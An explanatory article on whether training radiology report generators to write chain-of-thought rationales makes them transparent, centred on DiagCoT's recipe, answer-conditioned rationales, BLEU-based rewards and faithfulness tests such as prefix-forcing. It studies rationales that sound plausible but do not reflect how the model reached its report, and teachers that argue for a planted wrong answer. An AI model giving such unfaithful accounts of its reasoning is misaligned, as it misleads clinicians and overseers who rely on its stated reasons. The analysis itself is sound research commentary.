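# Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Make Medical Report Generators More Transparent?

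## Medical report generators, written rationales and the meaning of transparency

A medical report generator is an AI system that takes a medical image, most often a chest X-ray, and writes the report that a radiologist would otherwise write. Such systems are beginning to move beyond research. According to the company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has granted this status to software that drafts radiology reports. The designation speeds up a device's review but does not approve it for sale. Several research groups have also trained report generators to write out a chain of reasoning before the report, and present this as a gain in transparency. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, want clinicians to be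 able to inspect the evidence for each finding and trace the reasoning behind it. Whether written reasoning can make this possible depends on how these systems work and on which meaning of "transparent" is used.

### From image to report

A radiology report begins with the type of exam, the reason for it, any earlier images and the technique. The medical content follows in two sections, the findings and the impression. According to *All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide reviewed by committees from three radiology organisations, the findings list what the radiologist saw in each area of the body, including normal areas. The impression summarises the main findings and their possible causes, and the guide calls it the most important part of the report for doctor and patient. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues,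 2025) includes a sample report from its own generator, DiagCoT. The sample's findings cover the lungs, the space around them, the heart and the bones, and its impression is a single line, "No acute cardiopulmonary process."

Most of what a report leaves out is the reasoning behind its findings. For example, it records that there is no pleural effusion (fluid in the space around the lung) without explaining what in the image ruled the fluid out. A colleague who wants to know can call the radiologist and ask.

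Report generators are usually built on a vision-language model, which has three parts. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes them. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of feature vectors. A connector, typically a small neural network, converts those vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for text. The language model receives the image tokens, then a written instruction, and produces the report one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it uses the image tokens, the instruction and the report so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds one token to the report. LLaVA-Rad, the chest X-ray model that *CWCD* builds on, joins an encoder trained on biomedical images to a language model with seven billion parameters. Models for three-dimensional scans have the same three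 parts. In *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026), the connector may also compress the much longer sequence of features from a CT volume before the language model receives it.

### What the training loss leaves out

Developers adapt such a model to radiology by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They give it pairs of images and human-written reports and adjust its weights until it reproduces the reports token by token. Luo and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

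L_SFT = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X; θ)

where X is the image, yₜ is the token at position t in the human report, the tokens before it are y₁ to yₜ₋₁, and θ stands for the model's weights. Suppose the human report reads "small left pleural effusion" and the model has reached the last word. If it gives "effusion" a probability of 0.9, that position adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gives 0.1, the position adds 2.30. Training nudges the weights towards the first case, over every position in every report.

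The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, however they computed them. One might predict fluid from a rounded-off corner at the base of the lung, where fluid collects. Another might predict it from the word "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) a line earlier, because the two often appear together in the training reports. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that report generators take this kind of shortcut. Their example is cardiomegaly and fluid inside the lungs, which share a common cause in heart failure. The loss penalises the shortcut only on images where one finding appears without the other, and even then it only penalises the wrong word, whatever the reason for it.

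So a generator trained this way outputs conclusions but no account of how it reached them. The computation leaves traces inside the network, but these are arrays of numbers that nobody trained to be legible. Luo and colleagues list "implicit reasoning opacity" among the defects of ordinary SFT, and Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about chest CT report generators in *RadAgent*.

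### Adding a rationale

The proposed remedy is to have the model write a rationale, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer or report, usually between "think" tags. In DiagCoT's sample, the rationale covers the lung fields, pleural space, heart and bones in turn. Chain-of-thought supervision trains the model to write such rationales. It is still SFT, but each example contains a rationale as well as a report, and the model learns to reproduce both.

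Radiologists do not normally write such rationales down, so developers generate them with a teacher model, usually a larger one. In *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026), a language model receives the finished human report and a template, and rewrites the report as a sequence of observation, localisation, description, reasoning and conclusion. The result is an answer-conditioned rationale, meaning that the teacher model already had the correct answer when it wrote the text. The rationale reconstructs how someone might have arrived at the report, whether or not anyone reasoned that way.

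Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this comparison removes the need for a second network to estimate how good an output should be.

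### Five things that pass for transparency

A rationale might say, "The left costophrenic angle is blunted, which suggests a small left pleural effusion." The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, and fluid rounds it off. The quoted sentence could have at least five desirable properties, and developers use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" for more or less all of them.

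A written rationale may be transparent only in the sense that a clinician can read and follow it, which nobody can do with the network's activations. Roschewitz and colleagues offer readers a "fully inspectable trace" of their system's intermediate steps. A developer can ensure this kind of inspectability by design, since the text or log of steps is available to read.

It may also be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader. This one would convince most radiologists, because blunting of the angle is a textbook sign of fluid.

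Consistency is agreement in content between the rationale and the report. If both record a small left effusion, they are consistent, and anyone can check this by comparing the texts, without opening the image.

Grounding requires the image. A sentence reporting a blunted left angle is grounded if the patient's X-ray shows one, and a system can make that easier to check by marking the region. Huang and colleagues stress that a text-only rationale does not ensure grounding, because later steps may rely on the earlier text and drift away from the image. Their system therefore returns to specific anatomical regions as it reasons.

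Finally, the sentence may be faithful, meaning that the blunted angle actually led the model to report an effusion. This does not follow from the other four. Suppose the patient has an effusion, the angle is blunted, the marked box is in the right place and the report agrees with the rationale. The model could still have written "effusion" because "cardiomegaly" was on the line above. A reader would find no error in that report, but if the next patient had a large heart and clear pleural spaces, the same system might report fluid that is not there.

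Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions, which is close to the present case. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, and illustrate it with a judge who takes the explanation of a reoffending score to be the model's real reason.

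Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also warn that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. So when experts give a rationale high marks for traceability, as they did for the system of Huang and colleagues, the marks are useful evidence about the rationale and its fit with the report, but they do not show whether the model used the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they ask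 for faithfulness to be measured by degree, which may differ between tasks or kinds of input.

### Two routes to the same report

It is tempting to think that a rationale must be faithful because the model writes it first. The report comes afterwards, with the reasoning in view, so surely it rests on the reasoning. The architecture does not guarantee this. There are two routes by which the image can shape the report:

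image → rationale → report

image → report

The second stays open because the image tokens stay in the language model's input. When the model writes the first word of the report, it can attend to both the rationale it has just written and the image. Mediation is the influence that passes through the rationale. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) ask whether a medical model's rationale drives its answer or only accompanies a decision already made.

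Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used causal diagrams to show how input, reasoning and answer can be related in text-only models, where the input is an instruction rather than an image. In a causal chain, the input affects the answer only through the reasoning. Under a common cause, the input produces both the reasoning and the answer, with no direct link between them. In a full connection, which a language model's architecture permits by default, the input affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the diagrams to GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and describes reasoning under a common cause as "a post-hoc explanation conditioned on the latent belief".

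The diagram that fits can change from task to task within a single model. Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, by corrupting the numbers in its written reasoning. On school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 74% to 2%, so the answers depended heavily on the text. On the addition of long numbers, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, while planting a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 23%. The model is old and the tasks are far from radiology, but a result from one task probably can't settle the matter for a whole report generator either. A generator might take its statement about effusion from the rationale and its statement about heart size straight from the image.

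Srivastava and colleagues ran LLaVA-Rad on 100 chest X-rays and found that its attention to image tokens fell steadily as it wrote the report, while its attention to text rose. LLaVA-Rad writes no rationale, but a model that does begins its report only after a long stretch of text, so the direct route from the image might already have weakened by then. The report would then depend more on the preceding text and less on the image, which would be good for mediation but bad for grounding. However, attention weights are an uncertain guide to influence (Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that dispute their use as explanations), and an image that receives less attention can still influence the report directly.

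A developer can also try to close the direct route. The system in *EviAgent* (2026) first gathers evidence with specialised tools and then writes the report only from that evidence. If the writing step really receives nothing else, every finding in the report has to come through the evidence, but how the tools arrived at that evidence is still an open question.

### Agreement and dependence

A hypothetical example shows why the two routes matter in practice. Report generators A and B each process 100 chest X-rays, writing a rationale and then a report for every X-ray. For each model, the rationale and report agree about pleural effusion in 95 cases, so the two models are equally consistent.

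In every case, a researcher now stops the model at the end of its rationale and reverses the statement about effusion, so that "there is a small left effusion" becomes "there is no effusion", or the other way round. She leaves the image unchanged and lets the model continue from the edited text, a technique known as prefix-forcing. Model A's report reverses in 95 cases and Model B's in none.

The rationale and report agreed equally well in both models, but only A's report depended on its rationale. A takes the report's statement about effusion from the rationale. B generates the statement separately for each text, both times from the image, so the two match because they have the same source. Comparing the texts would not have distinguished the models, however many cases were included. The difference matters to clinicians because a mistake in A's rationale is the likely origin of a mistake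 in its report, and correcting the rationale and letting A continue will usually correct the report. Correcting B's rationale does not change its report.

This does not make A more accurate at reading images. A followed the researcher's edits even though they contradicted the image, so an error that A makes early in its rationale will also pass into the report. The experiment also does not show what led A to write the rationale. It tests whether the report depends on the rationale, and a separate test is needed for whether the rationale depends on the image.

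### Faithful to the text or to the weights

Suppose Model B detects effusions by the blunted angle, mentions the angle in its rationale, and then repeats the detection when it writes the report. The rationale would accurately describe how the model works, even though the model doesn't use the rationale's words to write the report.

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual from parametric faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness concerns whether the output follows the reasoning text in the model's context. Researchers test it by cutting the text short, inserting a mistake, or replacing the text with filler, and checking whether the answer changes. Parametric faithfulness concerns whether the text reflects what the model has stored in its weights. To test it, Tutek and colleagues retrain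 the model to erase the information in one step of the written reasoning, then ask for the answer with no written reasoning. If the answer changes and the model's other abilities survive, the step described something the model was using. If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the erasure may have missed its target or the model may have had a second valid way to reach the answer. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound.

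Tutek and colleagues argue that tests which edit the text are valid only when the input affects the answer solely through the explanation. They are right that editing cannot show that B's rationale misdescribes B, but the objection is too strong because editing can still show that B's report does not depend on the rationale. A clinician who hopes to steer the report by correcting the reasoning needs to know this.

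Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that the parametric approach also has a limitation: it covers only knowledge stated in the rationale and misses anything else that shaped the answer. They trained three small language models to score better on one kind of faithfulness and measured the other. Training for contextual faithfulness raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training for parametric faithfulness raised the contextual score in 47 of 55. Yet gains on one text-editing test often failed to carry over to another. The two kinds of faithfulness are related, but a single score on either is weak evidence. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the more general point that every measure of faithfulness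 is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions without images, and the parametric method would not transfer easily to a report generator. A researcher could try to erase a general rule that the model's weights may store, such as the rule that a blunted angle suggests fluid. But the weights do not store the fact that a particular patient's left angle is blunted, because that fact comes from the image.

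## The case for teaching the reasoning: DiagCoT's claim, recipe and results

Luo and colleagues built DiagCoT because they think ordinary SFT fails radiology in three ways: the model's reasoning stays hidden, a wrong word early in a report can lead to more wrong words later, and the reports often lack the structure that radiologists expect. They add that human reports are too concise to teach a model all it needs to know.

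DiagCoT's remedy is to train the model on the steps between the image and the report. The model should locate a visual feature, infer a pathological sign from it, and only then reach a diagnosis. For a small effusion, that would mean finding the corner at the base of the left lung, noting that it is blunted, and concluding that there is fluid.

The proposal is attractive in practice because hospitals already hold huge numbers of free-text reports. If a teacher model can turn those into reasoning, nobody has to annotate them by hand. Luo and colleagues trained DiagCoT itself on two graphics processors in about six and a half days.

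### What a reviewer could do with the steps

If a generator really worked in these three steps and wrote each one down, a radiologist who disagreed with its report about an effusion could find where the disagreement began. A rationale that described a sharp corner as blunted would show that the model had misread the image, while one that correctly described a blunted corner but then ruled out fluid would show that it had drawn the wrong inference. These mistakes need different fixes, and nobody could tell them apart from the report alone. The radiologist could also correct the faulty step and have the model rewrite everything after it. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review of prompting and fine-tuning methods, similarly argues that step-by-step prompting makes it easier to verify the reasoning and correct errors at each step.

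Huang and colleagues give an example from their system, ARIVE, which reported mild cardiomegaly that was absent from the radiologist's report. An earlier step in ARIVE's reasoning described the heart as mildly enlarged and included a box around it, so a reader could look inside the box and judge the claim.

They also had one radiologist review 100 of ARIVE's reports twice, first with the X-ray alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the reasoning as well. The radiologist found clinically significant errors in 8 reports the first time, and in the same 8 plus 3 others the second time. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The result is only weak evidence that the reasoning helped, because the session with the reasoning always came second, and a fresh look and the extra time could account for the three additional reports.

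Some of these uses require more of a rationale than others. A radiologist can check "the heart is mildly enlarged" against the image whatever led the model to write it. For this, the rationale only needs to be specific and should preferably point to a region. Tracing an error to its source requires a report that depends on its rationale, as Model A's did. In the cardiomegaly case, ARIVE could instead have worked like Model B and overestimated the heart's size twice, both times from the image. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that a fluent rationale could give an incorrect finding undeserved credibility.

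The argument for DiagCoT depends on whether its training pushes the model towards reasoning steps that are specific and correct, and that the report relies on.

### From reports to rationales

DiagCoT starts as Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model with seven billion parameters. In the first stage, alignment, Luo and colleagues fine-tune only the model's connector on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, leaving the image encoder and the language model frozen. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from more than 227,000 examinations, according to Huang and colleagues. After this stage, the model can write rough reports, but without rationales.

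In the second stage, Luo and colleagues use a teacher to train the model to reason. The teacher is a related model with 32 billion parameters, which they fine-tune on MIMIC-CXR with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They give the teacher the X-ray, an instruction to write a report, and the human report. They prompt it to refer to that report and "generate an appropriate thought process", going through the image step by step, stating a conclusion in the form of a report, and then verifying the conclusion.

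A verifier compares the teacher's report with the human one. If they don't match, the teacher tries again under one of four strategies, picked at random:

- explore a new line of reasoning;
- backtrack to an earlier step and continue from there;
- verify the current reasoning;
- criticise the current reasoning and correct it.

After three unsuccessful attempts, Luo and colleagues discard the case.

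DiagCoT adapts this procedure from *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), who designed it for written medical exam questions. In the original, the model that searches for an answer is given only the question, while a separate verifier has the correct answer and returns "true" or "false", so a failed attempt is a real failure to solve the problem. DiagCoT's teacher, however, has the human report from the start, so a retry mostly brings its text into line with that report.

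A report's correctness is also harder to judge. Chen and colleagues kept only questions with a single unambiguous answer, but two radiology reports can agree about an effusion and disagree about the size of the heart. Luo and colleagues do not define how close a match has to be to count as correct.

The retry prompts also carry over a feature of the exam setting. They include the claim "I have manually reviewed the reasoning", a statement that the teacher's conclusion is false, and an instruction that the teacher's own verification must agree. The prompt therefore determines the verdict in the "verification" passage at the start of a retry. If some of that passage remains in the finished rationale, a reader will see what looks like a model catching its own mistake.

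Once an attempt passes, the teacher rewrites the whole sequence as natural-sounding thought. The prompt suggests transitions such as "hmm", "oh" and "wait", and calls for richer, more detailed content, as if a doctor were explaining a diagnosis. In Luo and colleagues' formula, this step takes the earlier reasoning and reports as input, but not the image. Any detail the teacher adds would therefore come from its general knowledge of chest X-rays, not from re-examining this patient's. Readers also can't rely on a "wait" in DiagCoT's rationales as a sign that the model changed course, because it learned the word from text that the teacher was prompted to write in this style.

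A third model, with 72 billion parameters, then compares each rationale with the human report and keeps those that are consistent with it. This filter should remove a rationale that describes clear pleural spaces when the radiologist reported fluid. It is much less likely to catch one that reaches the right finding for an invented reason, such as citing a blunted angle when the fluid shows up some other way on the X-ray.

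Finally, Luo and colleagues fine-tune the aligned model on what is left. They now update the language model as well as the connector, and the loss covers both parts of the target:

L = − log P(ẽ, ỹ | x)

where x is the image, ẽ the rewritten rationale and ỹ the report that goes with it. Training ran for 1,136 steps of 16 examples, so the model saw at most about 18,000 different rationales. Both ẽ and ỹ come from the teacher. DiagCoT therefore learns the teacher's version of the report at this stage, which may differ from the radiologist's in wording.

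### Where localisation drops out

The prompts tell the teacher to examine image quality, anatomical structures, abnormal features and possible diseases, and to give each step a short title, which the rewrite then removes. They do not include the declared sequence of localisation, sign and conclusion, or require the teacher to name a region before describing a sign, or to describe a sign before drawing a conclusion. By contrast, the template in *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* has a separate place for localisation.

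The teacher produces text that covers the heart, lungs and bones in turn and ends with a summary, and DiagCoT learns to do the same. This resembles the checklist that many radiologists follow, and it probably makes the model less likely to skip an organ. But a sentence like "the lungs look clear" compresses the three steps into one. A reviewer can't tell from it where the model looked or which signs it ruled out, and so can't distinguish a misread image from a bad inference, which the three steps were mainly supposed to make possible.

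DiagCoT localises findings when a user asks it to draw boxes around areas of lung opacity. This is a separate task with its own prompt, and the boxes are the final answer. DiagCoT's reports and the rationales that precede them don't include boxes.

### A reward for matching words

In the last stage, Luo and colleagues apply GRPO. For each X-ray x and instruction q, the model samples a group of eight outputs, each consisting of a rationale and a report, and training maximises

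J = average over i of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ)] − β·KL(π_new ‖ π_ref)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of output i, its score relative to the group's average. The ratio ρᵢ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when it was sampled. The clip limits the size of a single update. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference model, with β set to 0.05.

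The score is the sum of two rewards. The format reward requires a rationale between "think" tags followed by a report between "answer" tags. The precision reward is a weighted mix of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr, which all measure how closely the generated report's wording matches the human report's. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of generated words that also occur in the human report. BLEU-4 combines matches for runs of one to four words, so it depends more on phrasing.

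Luo and colleagues describe these as clinical reward signals, but similar wording is only loosely related to clinical agreement. If the human text is "there is a small left pleural effusion", a report with "right" in place of "left" matches six of the seven words and gets a BLEU-1 of 0.86, although it puts the fluid on the wrong side. "Fluid blunts the left costophrenic angle slightly" describes the same finding reasonably well but scores 0.14.

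In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tested such measures on 30 cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed how to rank several candidate reports. BLEU reproduced the radiologists' ranking in 4 cases and ROUGE-L in 2. The cases were deliberately hard, and the test comes from the developers of a rival measure that passed all 30, so these figures understate how well BLEU would do on ordinary reports. The team also compared BLEU with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors on 50 further cases. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 depending on how the candidate reports had been selected. A model trained on this reward will probably learn some clinical accuracy and a good deal of house style.

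Neither reward depends on what the rationale says, which matters more for transparency. The format reward checks that the rationale is there, and the precision reward is calculated from the report alone. If two of the eight outputs have identical reports, but one rationale describes a blunted left angle and the other a sharp one, both receive the same score and the same advantage. Training then makes both more likely or both less likely. The rewards also don't check whether a rationale agrees with its own report.

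However, the advantage applies to the whole output, so training also reinforces the rationales that tend to come before high-scoring reports. If accurate reasoning leads to better reports, GRPO should favour it even though the reward doesn't score it directly. But this works only to the extent that the report already depends on the rationale. If the model takes a finding straight from the image, a wrong rationale doesn't lower the reward.

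Huang and colleagues trained ARIVE with direct rewards for the boxes it draws and the clinical observations in its reasoning, in addition to two rewards for the final report. When they removed the reward for the reasoning's observations, agreement between reasoning and report fell from 0.887 to 0.782 on 142 examples (an F1 score averaged over 14 types of observation, with a maximum of 1). The drop suggests that the content of a rationale suffers when training doesn't score it, though the reward still doesn't test whether the report depends on the reasoning.

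### What each stage adds

Luo and colleagues report scores after each stage and for several shortened versions of the recipe. Together these cover every combination of the three stages, tested on MIMIC-CXR:

| Training stages | BLEU-1 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 0.109 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Alignment | 0.189 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Rationales | 0.210 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| GRPO | 0.265 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
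| Alignment + rationales | 0.252 | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Alignment + GRPO | 0.282 | 0.107 | 0.065 |
| Rationales + GRPO | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| All three (DiagCoT) | 0.326 | 0.134 | 0.090 |

The rationale stage looks useful. Adding it raises BLEU-1 by between 0.04 and 0.10 in all four possible comparisons. The most important comparison is between the full recipe and the same recipe without rationales, where rationales raise BLEU-1 from 0.282 to 0.326 and BLEU-3 from 0.107 to 0.134. But adding rationales after alignment alone lowers BLEU-4 from 0.047 to 0.039, possibly because the model has switched from the radiologists' phrasing to the teacher's. GRPO, which rewards the radiologists' phrasing, then raises BLEU-4 to 0.090.

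Whether the reasoning text causes the improvement is less clear. Alignment trains only the connector, whereas the rationale stage also trains the language model, which has most of the parameters. Some of the improvement could come from the language model adapting to radiology. Luo and colleagues do not report a version of the second stage with the same cases and trainable parts but no rationales, which they would have needed to separate the two effects.

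The nearest substitute is the teacher, which DiagCoT fine-tuned on reports alone and also tested as a report generator. It scored lower on BLEU-1 (0.229 against 0.252) but higher on BLEU-4 (0.046 against 0.039) than the smaller model did after alignment and training on rationales. The two models also differ in size, model generation and how much of the network the training changed.

The versions trained without the rationale stage may still write out reasoning, because GRPO's format reward requires text between "think" tags regardless of which stages came before it. The scores of 0.282 and 0.326 therefore probably come from two models that both write rationales, only one of which learned to do so from the teacher.

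The largest gains on MIMIC-CXR come with GRPO, which here includes BLEU in its reward. A higher BLEU score after GRPO therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that the reports became more accurate. Luo and colleagues give no other kind of score for reports.

The gains are also smaller on unfamiliar data. On IU-Xray, a separate collection of chest X-rays, BLEU-1 rose from 0.302 after the first stage to 0.310 after the second and 0.336 after the third. BLEU-4 was highest, at 0.063, after the first stage, which used no rationales, and fell to 0.057 after the second and third.

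Luo and colleagues also compare DiagCoT with earlier systems that write no rationale. In their tests on MIMIC-CXR, DiagCoT scores higher than R2Gen, a report generator from 2020, on both BLEU-1 (0.326 to 0.275) and BLEU-4 (0.090 to 0.081). However, *A Medical Semantic-Assisted Transformer for Radiographic Report Generation* (2022) lists R2Gen at 0.353 and 0.103 on the same collection, above DiagCoT's final scores. This does not show that R2Gen is better, because the test sets and the preparation of the text may differ. The 2022 comparison put everything in lower case and dropped rare words, which tends to raise BLEU. Still, DiagCoT's lead over older systems depends on whose figures one uses.

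### Headline figures and tabled figures

The abstract gives one number for each of three tasks, and two of the three do not match the detailed tables.

In the abstract, the AUC for disease classification rises from 0.52 to 0.76. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the results table for CheXpert, another chest X-ray collection, DiagCoT averages 0.628 over 14 labels, which makes the improvement over the base model about 0.11 instead of 0.24. CheXagent, a competing model with three billion parameters, averages 0.627. DiagCoT is within a percentage point of chance on lung lesions, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung, which can be an emergency).

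The abstract reports that localisation mIoU rises from 0.08 to 0.31. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, averaged over cases. The table lists the base model's mIoU as 0.136, so the gain is 0.17 rather than 0.23. The 0.08 may come from the neighbouring column, where the base model's accuracy is 0.088. Even the final 0.31 is modest, because two boxes of equal size with that score share a little under half their area.

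The figures for report generation, 0.11 and 0.33, do match the table. They are BLEU-1 scores, though the abstract calls them just "BLEU". The same model's BLEU-4 score rises from 0.003 to 0.090.

The description of the method has smaller discrepancies. Luo and colleagues give the learning rate for alignment as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the text and 3 × 10⁻⁴ in a table, a 150-fold difference. One passage includes METEOR and CIDEr in the reward, while another lists only BLEU and ROUGE-L. These discrepancies don't undermine the general finding that the full recipe beats the base model on all three tasks, but anyone trying to reproduce the work would have to guess which settings to use.

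All of these numbers measure task performance. Luo and colleagues present DiagCoT as an approach to interpretable AI, but they did not score its rationales, systematically compare them with its reports, test whether changing a rationale changes the report, or ask radiologists to use the rationales. They list the restriction to chest X-rays, the general-purpose base model, the rule-based rewards and the lack of hospital trials as limitations, but not the untested rationales. They do, however, propose training a future reward model on expert-annotated reasoning.

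## Where training rationales come from and what the training loss requires

DiagCoT's second training stage drives down one quantity, the negative log-probability of the rationale and the report together. Write x for the image, r for the rationale and y for the report. Because the model writes r first and then continues with y, the chain rule of probability splits the loss exactly into two terms:

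L = − log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The first term falls as the model assigns the teacher's rationale a higher probability given the image. It is the ordinary report loss with the rationale in place of the report, so a shortcut can still lower it as much as reading the image does.

The second term falls as the model gives the report a higher probability after receiving both the image and the rationale. The formula leaves open how much the model takes from each. For a model that takes every finding straight from the image, as Model B did with effusions, P(y | x, r) equals P(y | x) whatever r contains, so the loss becomes

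L = − log P(r | x) − log P(y | x)

and the student can drive both terms down by learning to write rationales and, separately, to write reports. The loss contains no penalty for keeping the two skills apart.

### When copying pays

Relying on the rationale can still lower the loss. Suppose that, from the image alone, a student gives a probability of 0.7 to the report mentioning a small effusion. If the report does mention one, that statement adds 0.36 to the loss. Now suppose the rationale has just described a small effusion, and that rationale and report agree on this point in 99 of every 100 training examples. A student that copies the statement adds only 0.01. For an ideal predictor, the average saving from reading the rationale is the conditional mutual information

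I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the report that remains after seeing the image, and H(Y | X, R) is what remains after seeing the rationale as well. If the rationale adds nothing about the report beyond what the image shows, the saving is zero and the student loses nothing by ignoring it. A real network extracts less from an image than an ideal predictor would, so it may have even more to gain from a text that spells the finding out.

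When a teacher writes the rationale from the reference report, the rationale should make the report much easier for the student to predict. It repeats the report's findings, including judgement calls on which another radiologist might have differed, so the student can copy them instead of working them out. But to produce the rationale, the student still has to predict a radiologist's conclusions from pixels, with the same shortcuts available as before. The report may then follow the rationale closely, while how the student reaches the rationale is as opaque as how it used to reach the report.

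This is an inference from the loss and from how developers build their training data, and it could be wrong for any particular model. If it is right, editing r while leaving x alone should mostly change the report to match the edit, even where the edit contradicts the image. Swapping x while keeping r fixed should hardly change the report. If a researcher changes x and lets the model write a new rationale, the rationale and report should still agree, but both may miss the change. The effect should also differ between findings. Where nearly every report describes the bones as normal, the model can write that sentence from habit, but it has much more to copy from r when it reports the exact position of a catheter.

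Training also gives the student little practice at catching mistakes in a rationale. It learns to continue from the teacher's rationales, which developers have usually filtered for agreement with the report, but after deployment it continues from its own. It has seen few examples where it should rely on the image over the rationale, so an error in its rationale will probably carry over into the report.

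### Rationales written backwards from the answer

Answer-conditioned rationales became a standard tool in text-only language models before they reached radiology. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. This loop stalls on questions the model cannot solve. For those, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for a rationale, and then deleted the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". They called this rationalisation, and in their notation it replaces samples from p(r | x) with samples from p(r | x, y).

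Rationalisation raised the model's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A version fine-tuned to give answers alone reached 60.0%. On school mathematics, rationalisation raised accuracy only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Some correct answers came with poor reasons. Asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". In experiments that left some hints in the training data, it gave reasons for choosing an airport and then gave the hinted answer, a train station. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks on which guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor rationales. Much of a radiology report consists of such decisions. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a rationale that rules one out will usually reach the right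 conclusion, whatever its reasoning.

Their final model also needed hints for only 8.5% of the training questions. It found a rationale unaided for another 78.2%, and for those a correct answer was at least weak evidence of sound reasoning. DiagCoT's teacher is given the report in every case, so a correct conclusion is no evidence that the steps before it are sound.

A later study, *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), tested how a hint affects the model that writes the rationales by giving a teacher model a wrong answer labelled as correct. The teacher argued for the planted answer in 59.1% of cases, four to five times the rate of a teacher trained to work without the answer. Each test had only about 40 questions. In radiology, the equivalent would be a teacher that receives a report wrongly recording an effusion and describes a blunted angle to support it.

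Student models can also learn this habit. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on mathematical reasoning written with and without the answer in view. Those trained on the answer-conditioned text stated their own answer early more often, even though they were given no answer at test time. The gap was 9.4 percentage points on 387 problems that all the models solved. A report generator with this habit would name the effusion first and then add the blunted angle as support.

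*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) uses written case histories and gives its teacher model the diagnosis. A simple filter then deletes every explicit mention of the "ground truth" from one of two training sets. This removes the most obvious trace of the answer, but the teacher still chose the rest of the evidence to support a diagnosis it had been given.

Answer-conditioned rationales can still be useful. Someone who knows that an X-ray shows an effusion can often point to the right sign more reliably than someone who doesn't. But a separate check is then needed to establish that the sign is there.

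### Students that ignore what they write

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, found students that relied little on their rationales, although the copying argument predicts heavy reliance. They trained language models with three billion parameters to write a rationale and then answer a question. When they replaced half the words in the rationale at random, a student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on one set of commonsense questions.

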